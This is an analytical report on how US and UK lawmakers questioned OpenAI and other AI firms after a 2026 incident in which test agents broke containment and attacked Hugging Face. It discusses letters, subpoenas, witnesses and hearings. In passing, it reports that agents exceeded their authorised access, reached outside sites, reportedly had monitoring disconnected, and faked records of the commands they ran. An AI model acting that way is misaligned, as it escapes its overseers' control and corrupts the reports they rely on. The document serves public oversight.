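OpenAI's technical report of 26 August answered many of the questions in the first row. The Next Web suggested that the useful questions were now why OpenAI restarted its tests in July, who authorised the restart, and whom the team that saw the agents in May had told. Casar's questions do not cover who approved the restart, since he wrote them more than two weeks before the report came out.

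Blumenthal wrote later, after researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He noted the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had found out by June and cut off access, and he asked when the company learned that its agents might be using other sites. This is a good question because people outside the company hold some of the evidence. If OpenAI gave a date in August, for example, anyone could ask why its agents had lost access to the site two months earlier.

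On the same day Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sent OpenAI 16 questions due on 1 October. He chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, and his party controlled the Senate, so a subpoena was a more realistic next step for him. He also wanted internal communications and detailed technical information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Mother Jones described three of the questions. They covered why OpenAI continued the tests after signs of trouble, every case since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, and what it does to keep agents away from personal information. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its own report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

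Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley all wanted to know how often this had happened, but their questions covered different incidents and periods. Casar asked how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary, which could include a minor breach of permissions. Blumenthal wanted a list of incidents in which agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. Hawley asked about the whole period since the company's founding. OpenAI could truthfully give each of them a different number. If members agreed on one definition and one period before writing, they could compare the answers with each other and with those of other developers.

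Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models, the Associated Press reported. Agency specialists can handle sensitive technical material better than most congressional staff, but a senator would then have to get their findings from the executive branch. In a letter of 31 July, the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez asked for a briefing instead of documents (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). That was a reasonable way to start ten days after the disclosure, when few people outside the two companies knew which records to ask for.

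### What OpenAI sent back

OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, mostly by referring him to material that was already public. This included its own blog post, a conference talk, the outside researchers' assessment, and reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, whose software the agents had used for their message board. Mother Jones wrote that OpenAI had provided some of the logs, but Casar (2026), replying to OpenAI on 2 September, wrote that the company had "failed to release the logs" and did not mention receiving any privately. The members therefore probably received summaries rather than the logs.

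Casar listed nine points that he considered unanswered. At least four were about events outside the July attack or the completeness of OpenAI's search: how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, the reported cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, how many times models had overstepped their authority in the past year, and whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action. On the first of these, a footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The company had also not said what risk level it had assigned to the models under its own safety rules before the test, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

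OpenAI had thus said much more about an attack that was already public than about anything that was not. It may still have been counting incidents, since in late September, after a wider review, it disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. But a company that is still counting can say so and give a date. A committee should ask it to say, for each open question, whether it is still searching, is withholding the answer for a stated reason, or cannot answer because no record exists. The committee can then press the company on any question it leaves blank.

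Casar was not a neutral judge of the reply, since he was about to sponsor the House version of Bernie Sanders's bill to pause AI development. Still, anyone can check most of his nine points against the documents to which OpenAI referred him. He also called Anthropic's reply to a similar letter "insufficient", and his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) said that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. He gave both companies until 15 September to improve their replies.

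In OpenAI's first public response to Hawley, a spokesperson said the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. The company used the same words about Van Hollen's request. In that statement, the spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI would answer the 16 questions or hand over the documents. Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), an account of the hearing, mentions no reply from the company. By holding the hearing before the deadline, Hawley gave up the chance to question witnesses there about the answers, though he could still do so at a later hearing.

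### The METR and Redwood assessment

OpenAI's reply to Casar relied heavily on an assessment by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes in unusual detail what the researchers had and had not seen. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The company gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

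The researchers have strong evidence about the agents' behaviour during the main attack. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Their findings undermined the assumption in one of Casar's questions that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The researchers also found that agents had tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it really ran, though these were small trials.

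The assessment could not settle much about OpenAI's own conduct because the researchers had agreed to answer seven questions, all about the models, the test and what the agents did. Six were close to questions METR had proposed before, and the other was added at OpenAI's request. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. They also excluded whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern, which both Casar and Blumenthal asked about. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation, including how training had produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

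The two lawmakers differed on what period the researchers could examine. Casar wrote that they could look only at 26 June to 13 July, while Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote that they had data for a single week. OpenAI set the longer period, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The assessment therefore provides little information about the alert of 27 June and none about May. It also leaves out the days after 13 July, when the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

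The researchers could not run the main model involved, which was unreleased. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it even to its own researchers. The outside researchers could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would go further in a slightly different situation. The transcripts were also far too long to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They expected that those agents had made errors nobody caught.

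OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of the work. Citing its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. They stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the gaps they pointed out. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They also admitted worrying that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

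Casar called the researchers "hand-picked" and their access "supervised". That is fair but leaves out that Wijk and colleagues described OpenAI as forthcoming, and that the company invited them back twice when they said their data was incomplete. A committee can best use the assessment as a guide to what to request. The researchers gave OpenAI a private report with over 100 verbatim extracts, as well as earlier versions based on less data. A committee could ask for all of these by name. It could also ask for the transcripts from May and June, so that a second team could examine the period the first one missed.

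### Grounds for withholding

A company that resists a document request usually cites one of four reasons, most of which are weaker against Congress than in court. In AI, the most likely reason is trade secrets, since logs and prompts can reveal how a developer trains its models. No general rule of American law lets a company refuse a congressional subpoena on this ground. The concern is still legitimate, because committees leak and the Constitution protects members who publish what they receive. OpenAI had not released the exact instructions and scoring incentives it gave the agents. A competitor might learn something from them, but a few committee staff could read them without much harm to the company.

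Security is a better reason for a developer to delay giving details than to refuse them. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before a fix is available would help attackers. Casar asked how many such flaws OpenAI's models had found, whether the company had reported them to the software's maintainers, and whether anyone had fixed them. OpenAI could answer these questions without explaining how the flaws work, and could send the details later.

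Legal privilege mainly protects confidential advice between lawyers and clients. Congressional committees have long claimed that they may decide whether to respect it, but in *Trump v. Mazars* the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have been understood to keep it. In practice, committees often accept privilege claims for real legal advice. They should not accept them for an engineer's incident report merely because a lawyer received a copy. A privilege log lists each withheld document with its date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it, so staff can challenge doubtful claims without seeing the contents.

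Pending litigation is legally the weakest of the four. The Supreme Court held in *Sinclair v. United States* (1929) that Congress can demand information for its own purposes even if that information may also be useful in a lawsuit. A company will still worry that its answers will be used in court, and prosecutors sometimes ask a committee to wait. The British House of Commons has its own rule restricting discussion of active cases, but the rule covers only courts in the United Kingdom, so it would not prevent a select committee from asking about a Californian lawsuit against OpenAI.

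Most disputes end in a compromise over how the committee sees the material. The company may redact parts of a document, in which case the committee should ask it to note the reason beside each redaction. Another option is a confidentiality agreement. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, reproduces a letter to AI companies that came with a list of the documents he wanted and offered such an agreement for proprietary material. A closed briefing is quicker, but members hear the company's explanation and seldom see the records behind it.

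In a reading room, staff can study documents but not take copies away. This works for a board paper but would not work for the agents' transcripts, many of which are millions of words long. The METR and Redwood researchers could search them only because OpenAI let them run software over the whole collection and raised its usual limits on how much text they could process. A committee that accepts a reading room for transcripts like these should insist on similar tools and bring technical specialists who can use them.

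### Subpoenas from law enforcers

While members of Congress were writing letters, several law-enforcement bodies issued subpoenas to OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general, who had signed the preservation letter, issued one in August to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. In mid-September, Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* that the official leading the investigation said OpenAI had still not provided everything the state wanted. Like a letter, a subpoena doesn't guarantee a prompt or complete answer, although a state can ask a court to enforce it.

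California followed at the end of September. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office would determine whether OpenAI could be "held legally accountable", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the company said it looked forward to providing the information. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reported that they covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as the security incidents. This scope suggests the commission wanted to compare what the companies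 had told customers with what had happened.

These investigators look for breaches of existing law and normally keep what they collect confidential unless they bring a case, as California did against OpenAI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reported that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its Unfair Competition Law by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate oversight and misleading the public. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reported that the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

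This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, and much depends on what the state counts as losing control. If it is roughly right, the investigators obtained the kind of figure Casar asked for in August. Members of Congress could now ask OpenAI for the list behind that number. A committee could also ask the Federal Trade Commission, which may by law give Congress confidential material it has collected from a company, as long as it notifies the company of the request. The law allows this only for requests from either chamber or its committees, so Casar or Blumenthal could not rely on it when writing alone.

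## Choosing the witnesses

If Congress obtained the list of OpenAI incidents behind California's lawsuit, members would still need someone to explain it. An engineer could explain what counted as losing control of an agent, and an executive could explain why the company had made only some cases public. A policy director would probably need a briefing to explain either. Committees often let the company choose its witness, as New York's council did with SpaceX.

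### Who draws up the list

In Congress, committee staff look for possible witnesses and other majority members suggest names, but the chair has the final say. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, describes the chair as the gatekeeper. The minority's right to a day with its own witnesses dates from 1970 and exists in both chambers, but a majority of the committee's minority members must request it before the hearing ends. They seldom need to, because the chair usually lets the ranking member name a witness or two for the main panel. That is worth more to the minority than a separate day, which reporters would probably not cover.

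House witnesses from outside government must disclose any federal or foreign government money related to the hearing's subject, and whether they are a director or adviser of an organisation with an interest in that subject. The rule does not cover ordinary donations, so an analyst at a think tank that takes money from an AI developer might have nothing to declare, and a chair who wants to know about such funding has to ask.

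The members of a British select committee choose witnesses together, usually from proposals by the chair and the staff. Opposition members have no separate right to name witnesses. Labour had seven of the eleven seats on the committee that questioned the AI companies in October 2026, according to the membership list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It could have outvoted the other members, though select committees mostly choose witnesses by agreement. An inquiry normally begins with a public call for written evidence, and staff find many witnesses among those who reply.

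Ministers decide which civil servants appear. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, officials give evidence on behalf of their minister and under the minister's direction. An official who privately thinks a policy is failing is therefore unlikely to say so.

Outside organisations compete for places on the witness list. According to Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, interest groups take an invitation as a sign of their standing in a debate, and think tanks use testimony to show donors that they have influence. To win a place, organisations brief committee staff long before a hearing, offer a speaker at short notice, time a report to appear as a bill comes up and, in Britain, answer the call for evidence. Staff with a week to fill a panel tend to ring people already in their contacts. This favours organisations with an office in Washington or London, which the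 largest AI developers have.

### Who Congress has called in the past

Ban, Park and You assembled a record of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by the organisation they came from. Federal officials made up 25% of them. Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together supplied about 17%, state and local government 11%, and think tanks and universities 8%. The number of witnesses called by House committees peaked at 29,665 in the two years from 1977 and has since fallen to roughly a fifth of that.

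To find out what changes the mix of witnesses, Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on legislative subjects that considered a specific bill with those that did not, leaving out investigations, oversight and nominations. Without a bill, committees called a larger share of officials, researchers and corporations. With one, they called more witnesses, of more varied kinds, and a larger share came from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues explain this by what the chair wants. Before committing to a bill, a chair is free to learn about the subject, while afterwards the committee wants to find out who will support the bill and build a case for it. As a result, groups speaking for the people a law would affect tend to arrive late, after the bill has been written.

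Party control had a smaller effect. When one party held the House and the other the White House, the share of witnesses who were officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about one official fewer in every four hearings at the dataset's average of ten witnesses a hearing. The share from think tanks and universities rose by two points and the share from within Congress by about one. The share of officials fell only in hearings on subjects that the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. Democratic majorities called more union witnesses and fewer from trade associations than Republican majorities did, but about as many officials and researchers.

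Government will be divided in this way from January 2027. If the old pattern holds and AI counts as one of President Trump's priorities, hearings on AI bills will feature slightly fewer officials and more researchers. The finding has little bearing on the oversight hearings that Democrats are planning, where they want administration officials to testify precisely because the other party employs them.

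A change in Congress's own staff had a larger effect. In 1995 the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science and technology. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most (Energy and Commerce, and Science) with the rest. After the closure, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities at those two committees fell by at least 24% of its earlier level, relative to the other committees. Members presumably needed outside scientists more than before, but they had lost the people who knew which ones to call. Congress cut staff on all committees at the same time, so the comparison may not perfectly isolate the effect of the closure. It still suggests that a committee without technical staff will have trouble finding technical witnesses, and that on AI it would depend more on witnesses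 suggested by the companies.

The researchers also tried to measure how much analysis each kind of witness provides by counting words associated with reasoning and enquiry in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used the most of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the fewest. The gap was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. A chair shouldn't give this too much weight, because a fluent but evasive answer can contain many analytical words and a plain account of an injury hardly any.

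Dye looked more closely at academics, using witness records from 1969 to 2021. Dye counted only researchers at the most research-intensive American universities and left out presidents and deans, who usually speak for their institutions. These academics appeared at 21% of hearings and made up 18% of the panel at those hearings. To judge how new an issue was, Dye compared a summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier ones on the same broad topic. Two measures were based on wording, namely how many words had never appeared before and how often the rest had. Another used software that compares meanings, so that a hearing on "climate change" would not count as new just because earlier summaries used the term "global warming".

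On all three measures, academics had a larger share of the panel when the issue was newer. Think tanks and federal agencies had a smaller share, so committees were not simply calling more experts of every kind. Dye predicts that in the House Science Committee, where academics are common, their share would be about six percentage points higher at a hearing well above average in novelty of meaning than at one well below it. Across all hearings, academics average only about 4% of witnesses, and the same statistical result would add little more than one point.

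Dye attributes the pattern to how experts earn their living. A think tank or an agency needs lawmakers to use its work, so it avoids subjects that may never reach Congress. Professors answer mainly to other professors and can spend years on a problem that no politician has heard of. When the problem reaches Congress, they are among the few who know anything about it. Think tanks and agencies catch up later with material that is easier to read. The British committee's earlier inquiry into AI at work fits this pattern. It opened in April 2026 with Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall, both professors of computer science. According to the UK Parliament transcript, a witness called the companies' hype and marketing "so misleading".

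Frontier AI may be a partial exception, because AI developers employ many people who might otherwise be professors, and only the developers can study models they have not released. Dye did not compare academics with company researchers. Both datasets end before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so neither includes witnesses from the current wave of AI hearings.

### What each kind of witness can know

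The best witness is usually the person closest to the fact the committee needs. That person also has reasons to give a slanted answer, and a chair can plan for those reasons. The table gives the usual position of nine kinds of witness and a question that suits each.

| Witness | Knows first-hand | Reasons for caution | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Priorities, budgets and final decisions | Share value, lawsuits and reputation | Who can overrule a safety team that wants to delay a release? |
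| Policy director | The company's position on proposed laws | The job is to get favourable rules | Which duties would you accept in statute? |
| Safety or security lead | Tests, alerts and failed controls | Career, and a record to defend | Why did the tests restart on 7 July? |
| Former employee | Working practices up to the day they left | Strong convictions or a grievance; contracts and shares that discourage speaking | What happened to colleagues who raised concerns? |
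| Outside evaluator | Its own tests and the records it saw | Needs the developer's goodwill to get access again | What did you ask for and not get? |
| Official | The state's powers, and what companies told it | Loyalty to ministers; interest in a bigger budget | When did the company tell you, and what could you have done? |
| Smaller developer | The cost of complying with rules | Wants an exemption, or a burden on larger rivals | How many staff would this duty take up? |
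| Deployer | Faults in everyday use, and warnings from its supplier | Its contract, and its own liability to customers | Did your supplier tell you about the incident? |
| Injured third party | The damage, and when it learned the cause | Compensation, or business ties with the developer | What did you lose, and who told you? |

Companies prefer to send policy directors, who are used to committees and rarely say anything unplanned. At the New York City Council's October hearing, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Rob Sherman of Meta testified to two British committees in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that in February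 he called the government's approach to AI "really thoughtful and sensible". In October he again spoke well of the existing arrangements. MPs can rely on this testimony as a statement of what Meta wants, but they can't learn from it how Meta tests its models.

A safety or security lead can explain a test result but usually cannot promise that the company will change anything. A committee can address this by questioning the lead alongside an executive who has authority over releases. With the lead present, the executive cannot as easily say that someone else is responsible for the details, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did when House members asked him about smuggling. Some of what a security lead knows could help attackers, so part of the session may have to be private.

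Outside evaluators, such as the METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI, have a less obvious conflict of interest because they may word a report to protect their future access. A committee should ask them about the terms of their access as well as their findings.

Officials also have their own interests. In February 2026, three British regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they had most of the laws they needed to deal with discrimination and other harms to rights from AI, but lacked the money. The head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, a cut of 35% in real terms. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) also reported that the three favoured a coordinating body over a single powerful AI regulator. They may well be right, but existing regulators would naturally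 prefer larger budgets to a new competitor, and none of the three could block an AI product before its launch. A committee would learn more on this subject by asking the regulators what they had been unable to do.

Only the government can answer some questions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The same letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds AI research. Witnesses sometimes move between government and AI companies, and a committee chair can ask about this at the start of a hearing.

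Smaller developers and deployers tend to appear in inquiries about economic growth and seldom in those about safety. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face in November 2023, according to the transcript, *Large language models* (2023). Hugging Face fits several rows of the table because it develops some models, hosts many more for others and has been an injured party since July 2026. Its chief executive has vouched for OpenAI's intentions, but Hugging Face depends on AI developers for much of what it hosts, so a committee would do better to ask him about the stolen credentials than about those intentions.

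### The British session of 13 October 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 22 September. It asked them to say by 29 September whether they would send representatives, and to answer its questions in writing beforehand, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. The ten questions covered compulsory safety testing, what access the government's AI Security Institute should have to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives some examples, including whether firms would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour by their models.

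These were mostly questions about policy, and the companies sent policy people. The schedule in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) had three panels:

| Time | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Aengus Lynch (AI researcher), Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards), Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
| 3 p.m. | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
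| 4 p.m. | Henry de Zoete (AI Security Institute), Cat Little (Cabinet Office), Alexandra Jones (the business department) |

Each of the first two panels had an hour, or about 15 minutes per witness including the questions. Booth-Smith is a member of the House of Lords, so the committee could not have summoned him if he had declined.

The former employees could describe working at a developer from experience. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that they told MPs about commercial pressure, contract terms and financial disincentives that can keep staff from raising concerns. They knew less about recent events. Kokotajlo and Adler both left OpenAI in 2024, about two years before its agents built their message board. Some of the evidence was also second-hand. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher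 warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. MPs could not test such a remark with the witness who passed it on, but they could question someone from Anthropic an hour later.

The chair, Liam Byrne, appears to have planned for the former employees to testify before the companies. The first panel's evidence was "immediately put to" the companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). A company witness who has just heard an accusation cannot easily say that the company needs time to look into it. But because the former employees had already finished, they could not point out when a company's answer was incomplete.

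The clearest result of the second panel was that the firms disagreed about compulsory rules. Booth-Smith said that safety rules should be compulsory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reporting, and supported an international convention. When MPs asked Larter directly whether DeepMind would back a binding legal framework, he said the company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman answered that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) presented Larter's and Sherman's answers as a refusal to support the other firms' position.

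The companies had known the questions for three weeks, so these answers were probably prepared positions rather than concessions made under pressure. OpenAI had already told Congress that it wanted mandatory national requirements. The hearing added a direct comparison. DeepMind and Meta had to answer in public beside two competitors who had just accepted some form of binding rules, which made "standards" sound much more like a refusal than it would have in a letter.

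Byrne told Wired that he meant the session to expose the differences between the companies and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He had therefore reached a view before he heard the evidence, as chairs often have, and the witness list suited it. All four people on the first panel work on the risks of advanced AI, and none is known for arguing that those risks are exaggerated. The split between the companies is real whatever Byrne intended, but readers of the first panel's warnings should know that the committee did not invite an independent expert to rebut them.

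The policy heads could give MPs only limited help on technical matters. Duff Gordon said OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Booth-Smith said Anthropic's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quoted both men. To use either statement, a committee would want to know which test Astra failed and by how much, or how many of the vulnerabilities have been fixed. Those are questions for the people who run the tests and report the flaws, and none of them was on the panel.

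MPs also asked what would happen if Britain's intelligence services or the AI Security Institute warned that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would treat the warning as a top priority and could halt the model's training or release if it controlled the model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that both added that a developer does not always control a model hosted by another company. The cloud companies that host these models would have been the obvious next witnesses.

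The officials, who came last, explained how much the government could do about it. De Zoete acknowledged that if his institute considered a model dangerous, it could not stop the company from releasing it. The institute does not certify or approve models, and it can test them before release only if the developer hands them over. Infobae reported that when MPs asked Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, whether the whole regime was voluntary, she said that it was for the moment.

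None of this was secret, but the order of the witnesses made the officials' answers more striking. Two companies had just promised MPs that they would act on a convincing warning. The officials who would give that warning then told MPs that the company would decide whether it was convincing. If the officials had gone first, their answers would have been a dry description of the institute's legal status. The government also could not dismiss the admission as one person's opinion, because civil servants speak for their ministers. The committee later used it to argue for a law.

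Nobody on the list had suffered harm from an AI agent or used the companies' models in an ordinary business. The committee had heard from some users earlier in the year, in its inquiry into AI at work. The transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows that witnesses on 16 June included the Federation of Small Businesses and the founder of a company called Sidgrove. A UK Parliament (2026) schedule for the same inquiry lists the Trades Union Congress and United Learning, which runs schools. MPs questioned these witnesses about jobs and skills before the Hugging Face attack, so they could not ask what the witnesses' suppliers had told them about it.

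### The Senate's panel of May 2023

The Senate's best-known AI hearing, on 16 May 2023, had only three witnesses. The Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology called Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises the industry. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Josh Hawley was its ranking member. The two senators wrote separately to OpenAI in September 2026.

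Critics objected that two of the three witnesses worked for companies that sold AI, and that nobody spoke for people it had already harmed, for instance through biased hiring software or false arrests. The panel also included no government official who could explain what existing agencies could do, and no former OpenAI employee who could describe how the company made decisions.

The Senate hearing did have one advantage over the British session, which was that the company and its critic sat at the same table. When Altman answered a question about his worst fears by talking about jobs, Marcus told the senators that jobs were not really Altman's worst fear, and Altman then gave a fuller answer. Kokotajlo and Adler had no chance to challenge Duff Gordon's answers to MPs in the same way.

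The subcommittee filled some of the gaps at later hearings. In July 2023 it called two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2024 it heard from four people who had worked at AI companies or served on their boards, among them Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director. Senators had more time with each witness this way, but Altman had testified 16 months before the insiders and was not there to answer them. The British committee heard both sides in one afternoon. It could also have had the benefit of a mixed panel by keeping one former employee at the table while the companies gave evidence.

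## What hearings with a few executives can and cannot establish

A public hearing works better for getting a company to state its position than for finding out what happened inside it. Company witnesses usually know the subject in advance, and each lawmaker has only a few minutes to question them. Even so, the AI hearings since 2023 have given lawmakers some things that an exchange of letters probably would not have.

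### What lawmakers can get from a hearing

Testimony gives lawmakers a dated statement from a named person, often under oath. The oath has limited force because a witness commits perjury only by knowingly saying something false. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury and charged nobody. The testimony still hurt the industry, because reporters and lawyers could compare it with internal company papers that leaked soon after. A committee therefore usually learns more from sworn answers about past events, such as the day a chief executive first heard of an incident, than from sworn opinions.

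A company can also make a promise that outsiders can check later. In Sydney on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a committee of the Australian parliament that the company would now notify organisations of a breach even before it fully understood what had happened. Any organisation that OpenAI then notifies can compare the date of the breach with the date of the message.

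When several companies testify together, lawmakers can see where they disagree, and a company then has more trouble claiming that the whole industry rejects a proposal. At the Senate hearing of May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a new agency to regulate AI, while IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed one and preferred rules for particular uses. Companies at the British session of October 2026 also disagreed about compulsory rules.

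Hearings can also help a bill advance. In January 2024 the heads of five social media companies testified to the Senate about child safety. Snap, one of the five, endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act days before the hearing, and the Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 that July. But despite the attention, the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, so it did not become law.

Lawmakers can occasionally prove something on the spot, without relying on a company's word. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that the speaker of New York's council, Julie Menin, showed on 16 October that the company's Grok chatbot could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. This works only with products that the public can use, so councillors could not have tested the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in the same way.

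### Short rounds and political speeches

An exchange in the Senate hearing of May 2023 shows how a short round of questions can leave a misleading impression. At the end of his turn, the Republican senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman, who was under oath, said that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy joked that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent, but did not ask whether he owned any of the company through a fund.

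Altman had an indirect financial interest in OpenAI, though apparently a small one. Later in 2023, OpenAI stated on its web page about its structure that he held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that he still had a tiny amount of equity through that fund, and that he had sold some he once held through a fund run by Sequoia, a venture capital firm.

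Altman's answer to the Senate was false only if "equity" includes a share in a fund that owns equity. Many people would say it does not, and a prosecutor would have had a weak case. But Altman was advising senators on how to regulate his own company, and some of them probably understood him to have no financial interest in its success. He had also invested in firms that could profit from working with OpenAI. Reddit, in which he was a large shareholder, agreed in May 2024 to supply OpenAI with data. A senator with more time could have asked about all his direct and indirect interests. A committee could also ask every witness to list such interests in writing before the hearing.

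Members also spend some of their few minutes making speeches. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park, one of the three researchers behind the record of congressional witnesses, studied grandstanding, which she defined as using a hearing to send a political message to the public instead of gathering information. She used 12,820 transcripts of House committee hearings between 1997 and 2016. People recruited online judged a sample of members' statements, and Park used their judgements to train software that scored the rest.

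Park found that members with little power over legislation grandstanded more. Minority members grandstanded more, especially when the other party controlled both Congress and the White House, and ordinary members of powerful committees did it more than their chairs. Grandstanding was also more common in committees on foreign affairs and national security, where the president makes many of the main decisions. Park reported in *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023) that House members who grandstanded more won a larger vote share at the next election. If voters reward grandstanding, asking members to stop probably won't reduce it.

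Park found the most grandstanding among members in the position House Democrats were in during 2026. Democrats may make fewer speeches once they control committees in January 2027, although her data are ten years old and hearings on AI could easily be different. Her scores are also a poor guide to whether a member got a useful answer, since a hostile speech can end with a good question.

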